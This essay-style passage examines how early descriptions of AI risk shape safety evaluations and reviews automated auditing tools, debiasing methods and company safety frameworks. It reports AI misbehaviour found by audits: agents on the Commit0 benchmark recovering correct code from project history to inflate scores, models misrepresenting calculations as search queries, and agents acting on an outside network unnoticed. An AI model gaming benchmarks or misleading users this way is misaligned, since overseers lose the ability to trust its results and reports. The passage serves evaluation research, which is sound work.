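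Hindsight is the main weakness of a hindcast, as it was in the search for early warnings after Three Mile Island. Reviewers who know what went wrong may read an old, vague test as either covering the incident or missing it. Organisers could mix real incidents with invented ones and ask reviewers which the old tests would have caught, without telling them which are real. The invented incidents would also show whether the tests were better at covering incidents that fitted the original description of the risk than those that did not. Including problems that the tests caught before release would give a fairer picture of how well the tests worked. No developer appears to have published a hindcast of its whole evaluation programme.

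### Open-ended search

The Singapore Consensus lists fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release among its research priorities. This screening can reveal a framing effect if it repeatedly finds serious problems that evaluators could easily have tested for but that fall outside their original description of the risk. Researchers have developed several versions of this screening since 2025.

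Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool that uses one AI model to audit another. A researcher outlines a situation in a "seed instruction". The auditor model invents the details, plays the user and simulates the other systems that the tested model can access. A third model then scores the transcript. In the first published trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and scored the transcripts on 36 dimensions. Some models tried to report a fictional company for conduct described in the documents as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models were responding partly to the structure of the story. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seed instructions, including some on collusion between agents. Prandi and colleagues had found no questions on that topic in the six public benchmarks they analysed.

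Other searches start from what people and agents do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes testing a new model by having it write the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, with identifying details removed. Because the users chose the topics, the evaluators' ideas about danger have less influence on what the model faces. AlgeriaTech News reports that a model presented its calculations to users as search queries, a problem that fell outside all of OpenAI's preset evaluation categories. It also relays a claim that automated auditing would have caught this before release, which sounds more like a retrospective test than a discovery made in time.

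*Hodoscope* (2026) directs human reviewers to the most distinctive patterns in agents' behaviour instead of relying on a list of known misbehaviours. With this method, the researchers discovered that agents taking the programming benchmark Commit0 could recover the correct code from the project's stored history, and that this had inflated the scores of five models. The benchmark's users had treated those scores as measures of programming skill, and a search limited to known types of cheating might have missed the flaw.

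### Frames in the search itself

Someone still has to tell an automated auditor what to look for and how to score it. Anthropic advises drawing ideas for seed instructions from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, all of which may reflect existing descriptions of risk. The mix of instructions also affects the scores. Suppose a model deceives users in half of the situations that give it a reason to. If 10 of 100 seed instructions create such a situation, its overall deception rate is 5 percent, and if 40 do, it is 20 percent. Anthropic calls the share of instructions that could elicit a given behaviour "largely arbitrary" and recommends comparing models with one another instead of relying on absolute scores.

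The auditor can also produce the behaviour it is looking for. When Anthropic tested whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked leading questions about whether any authorities should know. The trainers of the chimpanzee Nim similarly prompted his signs without realising it. According to Anthropic, naming the target behaviour in the instructions helps the auditor find it, but can make the auditor push the model towards it in unrealistic ways.

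The most direct evidence comes from Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*. They used Petri to test coding agents with four pairings of an auditor model and a tested model, running about 20 audits per pairing in each condition. In one condition, the auditor could read records of how the tested model had behaved on a related benchmark. This raised the average reward-hacking score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the increase remained when the researchers removed the records and left only the benchmark's abstract, a one-paragraph description of the problem. With another team's seed instructions, which defined reward hacking differently, adding the records made no clear difference on the same scoring system.

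This comes close to randomised redescription, with AI models in place of human evaluators. Including the abstract in the auditor's instructions greatly changed how much reward hacking the audit found in the same models. But the auditor may also have learned from the abstract how to set up a situation in which cheating is tempting, so framing may not explain the whole change. The comparison was also exploratory, and Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect of the extra material on the other two behaviours they studied, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

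Instructions had a similar influence in a study of software auditing. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) compared AI agents given different instructions for finding faults in Rust code. Without a list of objectives, the agents readily reported memory errors. One of the two models never reported faults in the written conditions that programmers must meet to use certain risky functions safely. Naming such faults as an objective made agents look at those conditions, but not systematically.

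Sensible scoring rules can still carry a frame. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) has a model go through records of agents at work and name each failure it finds. The model must describe observable behaviour, avoid vague labels such as "confusion" and support each finding with a quotation from the record. These rules discourage speculation about motives. But the suggested forms for the names, such as "failure to" do something required or an action "despite" an explicit constraint, describe what the agent did wrong. A model that names failures this way may be less likely to report that the instructions were contradictory or the task impossible, which was a large part of the explanation for the Hugging Face incident.

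Organisations can test automated auditors for framing effects at little cost, because running 97 audits under each of two descriptions requires only computing time. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) added 12 rephrased seed instructions to its original 12 to make its results less dependent on exact wording. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before the main study. Organisations should also report findings per audit, since running more audits produces more findings. These tests do not show how human evaluators respond to a description, but they are directly relevant wherever automated auditors do the evaluating.

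### Comparing institutions

Researchers can study framing effects in decisions with real consequences by comparing organisations that described the same risk differently. They look for organisations that faced much the same hazard and had similar resources, and use dated documents to find out how each described the risk before it had a test for it. A framing effect is more likely if the organisations' tests and thresholds then differ in the way their descriptions would suggest, and still differ after the organisations have seen the same evidence.

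Comparing how programmes change over time is better than comparing them at a single moment. In an invented example, two government institutes each devote 40 percent of their tests to cyberattacks. One starts describing its task as protecting national security, and two years later its share is 70 percent. The other keeps its old description, but its share still rises to 60 percent because models have become better at hacking. Looking only at the first institute would suggest an effect of 30 percentage points, but subtracting the 20-point rise at the second leaves 10. This estimate assumes that both shares would have risen equally without the new description.

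Researchers can already make such comparisons after the fact, for example between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's treatment of persuasion, or between American and Chinese rules on chatbots. But because they know the outcomes when they choose the cases, they can easily pick pairs that support their view. They could instead choose the institutions now and publish predictions. The Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of AI agents describes the governance context in jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. Researchers could record how each jurisdiction describes these risks, predict which tests each will require by 2028, and later have someone else check the predictions. Apparently, no one has published a study of this kind.

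Institutions may choose descriptions to suit decisions they already favour, and publishing predictions would not solve this problem. There are also few institutions to compare, and they copy one another's tests, so an early difference may disappear even if it once mattered. A difference between two institutes would be much more convincing evidence of a framing effect if a randomised experiment produced the same difference between evaluators who read one institute's description and those who read the other's.

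## How an established description can be reopened

An organisation that suspects an early description of a risk has narrowed its tests can try to change how its staff judge the risk or change the rules they work under. Psychologists have tested ways to improve judgement in randomised experiments since the 1980s, but almost never on people who evaluate AI. Rule changes have much less evidence behind them, and most of the relevant rules in AI governance are too new to have been used much.

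### Remedies for judgement

Discussion can help reopen a description if the participants have read different accounts. In a 2003 experiment, the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people an article on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue in small groups. If everyone in a group had read the same article, its influence survived the discussion, but the articles' influence disappeared in groups that included readers of both.

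An evaluation team that works from a single incident report resembles the first kind of group. Before the team meets, its manager could write a second account of the same log, describing an unplanned upload of customer records as a product defect instead of a security breach, and give it to half the team. This takes little work, but it may work less well than in the experiment because a junior tester may not want to contradict the head of security.

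Someone working alone can try to imagine that the first description is wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and one on how they check a first impression of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. This corrected participants' judgements more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A general reminder to keep an open mind is therefore probably a weak remedy.

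The closest evidence on officials comes from *Designing to Debias*, by Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, which tested numerical judgments by 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants set a maximum number of days for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance out of 100, each time after seeing a high or low figure. Half also had to give two reasons why that figure was inappropriate.

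| Decision | Average answers after a low and a high figure | Gap | Average answers with two reasons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | 3.7 and 23.7 | 20.0 | 5.2 and 19.0 | 13.8 |
| Performance rating | 69.7 and 88.2 | 18.6 | 71.7 and 81.6 | 9.8 |

Giving reasons removed about a third of the first gap and nearly half of the second. This is relevant to AI thresholds because officials who set a new limit often start from an existing one, as the American states did with 10²⁶ operations. But the researchers told participants whether the figure was too high or too low, and some may have just followed the hint. An official reviewing an AI threshold has no such hint and would have to argue both sides. Nagtegaal and colleagues also cite a study of hindsight bias in which asking for two reasons helped but asking for ten did not. They suggest that people who struggle to find more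 reasons may conclude that the original figure was right.

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), designed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst makes a table with possible explanations as columns and evidence as rows, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies. For the uploaded customer records, the columns might be a gap in isolation, an unclear instruction and a tendency acquired in training.

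Trials of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have had mixed and mostly disappointing results. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, report on the same experiment with 50 intelligence analysts. Half were trained in ACH and used it on a task with four hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. They were no more accurate than the untrained analysts, and the probabilities they assigned were less coherent. Most of them ignored the rule to count only inconsistent evidence. Of the untrained analysts, 80 percent drew up a table similar to the one used in ACH without being asked, so the two groups' methods were more alike than planned.

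*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, by Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, divided 191 law students into a group that learned about the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and a group that learned about biases in general. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, which left little bias for ACH to correct, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the ACH table. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner and Adelman used a more complex task and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience as analysts. American and British government handbooks nevertheless feature the method, which Dhami and colleagues find surprising because so few studies had tested it.

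ACH also ignores how common each explanation was beforehand. Suppose that 90 percent of unplanned uploads come from unclear instructions and 10 percent from a trained tendency. The log of one upload contains an odd detail that appears in 40 percent of the first kind of case and 80 percent of the second. An analyst who marks this detail as inconsistent with unclear instructions, and finds nothing inconsistent with a trained tendency, will favour the tendency. But the probability that unclear instructions caused the upload is still about 82 percent (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and 0.36 / 0.44 ≈ 0.82).

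The 50 analysts in the experiment received the hypotheses in advance, so the experiment could not show whether drawing up a table helps people think of an explanation they had missed. An evaluation team trying to reopen a description mainly needs that kind of help, so it could reasonably use the table to list explanations and leave out the scoring.

### Starting from losses

Many AI safety frameworks begin with a list of capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and then consider what harm could follow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems such as aircraft, analysts instead begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they ask what would happen if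 someone took it wrongly, too early, too late or not at all.

For the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, an analyst could have started from one possible loss, damage to another organisation's systems. Agents acting on an outside network without anyone's knowledge could cause that loss, and pausing the run could prevent it. The analyst would then have asked who could pause the run, what signal they would need and how quickly it would reach them. OpenAI took eight days to notice the intrusion. The analyst's questions are easier to think of with hindsight, but none depends on how well a model can exploit software flaws, which is what the tests measured.

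Among developers, Meta comes closest to this approach. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria for the non-profit SaferAI. They describe how Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, then maps the causal pathways to each and lists the capabilities that would make it possible. As a demonstration, the engineer Simon Mylius applied STPA itself in 2025 to a published scenario about a hypothetical AI agent and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis could miss. No developer appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for its own testing programme.

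A list of losses is still a description, and it can leave things out. OpenAI dropped persuasion because of how it defined severe harm, in deaths and dollars. Meta started from outcomes, but its list covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, much the same dangers that other companies identified by listing capabilities. Starting from losses is most likely to change the tests if people outside the safety team, such as those who handle complaints or treat patients, help write the list.

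### Rules, reviews and legal powers

OpenAI and Meta have written criteria for deciding which risks to include. Most of the other companies give little or no explanation for their choices. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies on documenting why they exclude a risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 received more than 10 percent of the available score. Cohere, a Canadian developer, says it leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replication because the methods for studying them are immature. This reasoning and OpenAI's rule that a risk must be measurable both keep a danger off the list until someone else has worked out how to study it.

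Companies have committed even less to finding new risks. Nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero on this, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for identifying new risk categories in its 2023 framework, but not in the later version. Meta is a partial exception, because it describes workshops with experts and commits to designing new assessments if the workshops reveal a new kind of threat.

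These scores cover only what the frameworks promise, and SaferAI helped write one of those frameworks, G42's, which came third overall. Anthropic and OpenAI both run open-ended searches that their frameworks may not mention. But a company can easily cancel a search it hasn't promised, and it has no stated duty to act on what the search finds.

A more balanced rule would cover both opening and closing categories. For example, a company could promise to open a category whenever an open-ended search finds the same serious problem in two different models, and to close one only after a year of negative results and an outside review. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped or demoted categories under its criteria but promoted none.

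Scheduled reviews let people ask whether the list is still right without waiting for an accident or accusing a colleague of a mistake. California's law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories assess their frameworks at least annually and keep a log of how and why they revised them. Microsoft promises to review its framework every six months. The California requirement began only in January 2026, so there is no record yet of what several rounds of such reviews achieve.

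A scheduled review can still be a formality if the same staff ask whether each existing category remains important, because they will probably say yes. They would learn more by sorting the past year's incidents, complaints and unexpected test results into those that fit an existing category and those that don't. They also can't rely on existing standards for a fresh view, because Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose systems and were written for narrow ones.

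Legislators can make a threshold easier to revise by letting an official body change it without a new law. The European Commission has this power over the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change. But adding a new area to the Act's high-risk list requires legislation, as it would have under the 2021 proposal. California's technology department can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to pass. Apparently neither the European threshold nor the Californian one had changed by October 2026.

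### Reserving tests for unlisted problems

An evaluation programme can set aside part of its budget for tests that do not belong to any category. In terms of the urn model, this gives unlisted problems a share that earlier results cannot reduce. The amount needed depends on how often the problem occurs. If a behaviour appears independently in a share *p* of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

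1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A behaviour that appears in 10 percent of runs has a 65 percent chance of appearing at least once in 10 runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and an 88 percent chance in 20. A laboratory that conducts 400 runs could therefore reserve only 5 percent of them, or 20 runs, and have a good chance of seeing a common problem that nobody had listed.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Seen in 10 runs | Seen in 20 runs | Seen in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
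|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

Small reserves are nearly useless for finding rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears once in a thousand runs, testers have only a 2 percent chance of seeing it in twenty runs, yet a company with a million daily users could see it a thousand times a day. Testers can improve their chances by creating situations that make a particular failure more likely, but they need some idea of the failure to do so, and the reserve is meant for problems nobody has thought of.

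The variety of the runs matters as much as their number. An average of 10 percent could mean that the behaviour appears in a tenth of the runs in every situation, or that it appears in every run of one situation in ten and never in the others. In the second case, 20 runs of a single randomly chosen situation have a 10 percent chance of revealing the behaviour, while one run in each of 20 randomly chosen situations gives an 88 percent chance.

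Someone also has to recognise the problem. Suppose the behaviour appears in 10 percent of runs, and only one reviewer in five would see anything wrong with it. If a different reviewer reads each of the 20 runs, the chance of a report is 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰). If one reviewer reads them all, it is 18 percent, because that person has a four in five chance of missing every example. If everyone at the company shares a description that makes the behaviour look normal, the chance is zero however many runs there are. OpenAI came close to this situation before the Hugging Face incident, when the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. A reserve should therefore include time for reviewers from outside the team, and someone with the authority to follow up their reports.

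### Running the old and new tests together

Replacing a test can break a series of results that people rely on. In a bridge study, evaluators run the old and new tests on the same models to separate changes in the models from changes in the measurement.

In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks for estimating time horizons and re-estimated Claude Opus 4.5 on it. The model's 50 percent time horizon was 289 minutes on the old set and 320 minutes on the new one, a rise of about 11 percent. The model had not changed, so none of that rise was progress in AI. Anyone who compared its old figure with a later model's figure on the new set would have credited the later model with 31 minutes that came from the change in tasks.

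The old figures can't all be converted by multiplying them by 1.11, because the ratio differs between models. GPT-5's estimate rose 56 percent, from 137 to 214 minutes. The uncertainty is also large: METR's original 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. Comparing the old and new estimates therefore shows roughly how much the new tasks changed the result, but not which estimate is right.

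METR meant its two sets to measure the same thing. When a new description of the risk leads to a test of something else, there may be no way to convert results from one test to the other, and a bridge study has a different use. For example, a hypothetical company has tested chatbots for wrongly agreeing with users in single replies, and now wants to test whether they come to endorse a false belief over a month of conversation.

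| Model | Old test: single replies that wrongly agree | New test: histories that end in endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% |
| B | 5% | 12% |
| C | 9% | 35% |

Model A does best on the old test, but B clearly does best on the new one, so the new test adds information. Suppose the company released only models that scored below 6 percent on the old test, so A and B passed and C failed. If it now sets the limit on the new test at 40 percent, all three pass, including C, which the old rule would have blocked. The company may have a good argument for this, but without the bridge between the two tests, nobody outside the company would know that the new limit needed justifying.

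A bridge study has to happen before every model scores nearly 100 percent on the old test and before developers withdraw the earlier models. Once either happens, it is too late to make the comparison.

### Telling a correction from a relaxation

The main objection to all these remedies is that a company can use a new description to escape an old promise. Its claim that a limit is outdated, or that a risk fits better under another policy, may be true and may also save it money. Remedies that make revision easier also make this kind of escape easier, and a badly chosen threshold that a company cannot change may protect the public better than a sensible one that it can change whenever it likes.

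Recent revisions partly support this worry. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. In September 2025 Google DeepMind revised a threshold that had given doubled research speed as an example, replacing it with the vaguer "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also let itself consider competitors' models when deciding whether added risk was acceptable. The same revision added harmful manipulation, so one document can correct an omission while weakening a standard elsewhere. The companies may have had good reasons, or kept stricter rules internally, but outsiders cannot tell without a published explanation.

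Stelling and colleagues contrast these cases with Anthropic, which gave extensive public reasons for dropping its unilateral pledge to pause. Readers could at least examine those reasons, but the commitment still became weaker.

A revision is more reassuring when the company stated the rule for it before knowing which models would benefit, but the content of the rule also matters. If OpenAI ever uses its stated option to relax its requirements after a competitor's release, it will be following its own rule while lowering its standard. A rule tied to evidence about the hazard, such as a specified trial result, is much harder to use this way than one tied to what competitors do.

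Publishing the results of both the old and the new test lets readers see when the standard has been relaxed, as in the example of model C. Outside evaluators could provide these results, but none of the 12 companies in SaferAI's review promised to let outsiders write their reports without interference. Readers have good reason to be suspicious of a company that publishes only the new result shortly before releasing a model that would have failed the old test.

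The decision should also belong to someone who does not gain from the release. OpenAI's board can reverse its leaders' decisions. Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board, on changes to its policy. G42 promises annual external audits, but these check whether the company complies with its framework, not whether the framework should change. None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop a company from dropping a category. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but a company may be able to avoid the fine by first amending the framework and publishing a justification.

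The direction of several revisions together can also help show whether they were honest corrections. If early thresholds were as likely to be too strict as too lax, honest corrections should go both ways, and five relaxations in a row would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time (1/2⁵). But people who face an unfamiliar danger may start with strict rules on purpose, so honest corrections would mostly loosen them. After 1979, almost all changes to the American rules on recombinant DNA relaxed them. Some biologists stood to gain from this, but they had experimental results that anyone who distrusted their motives could check.
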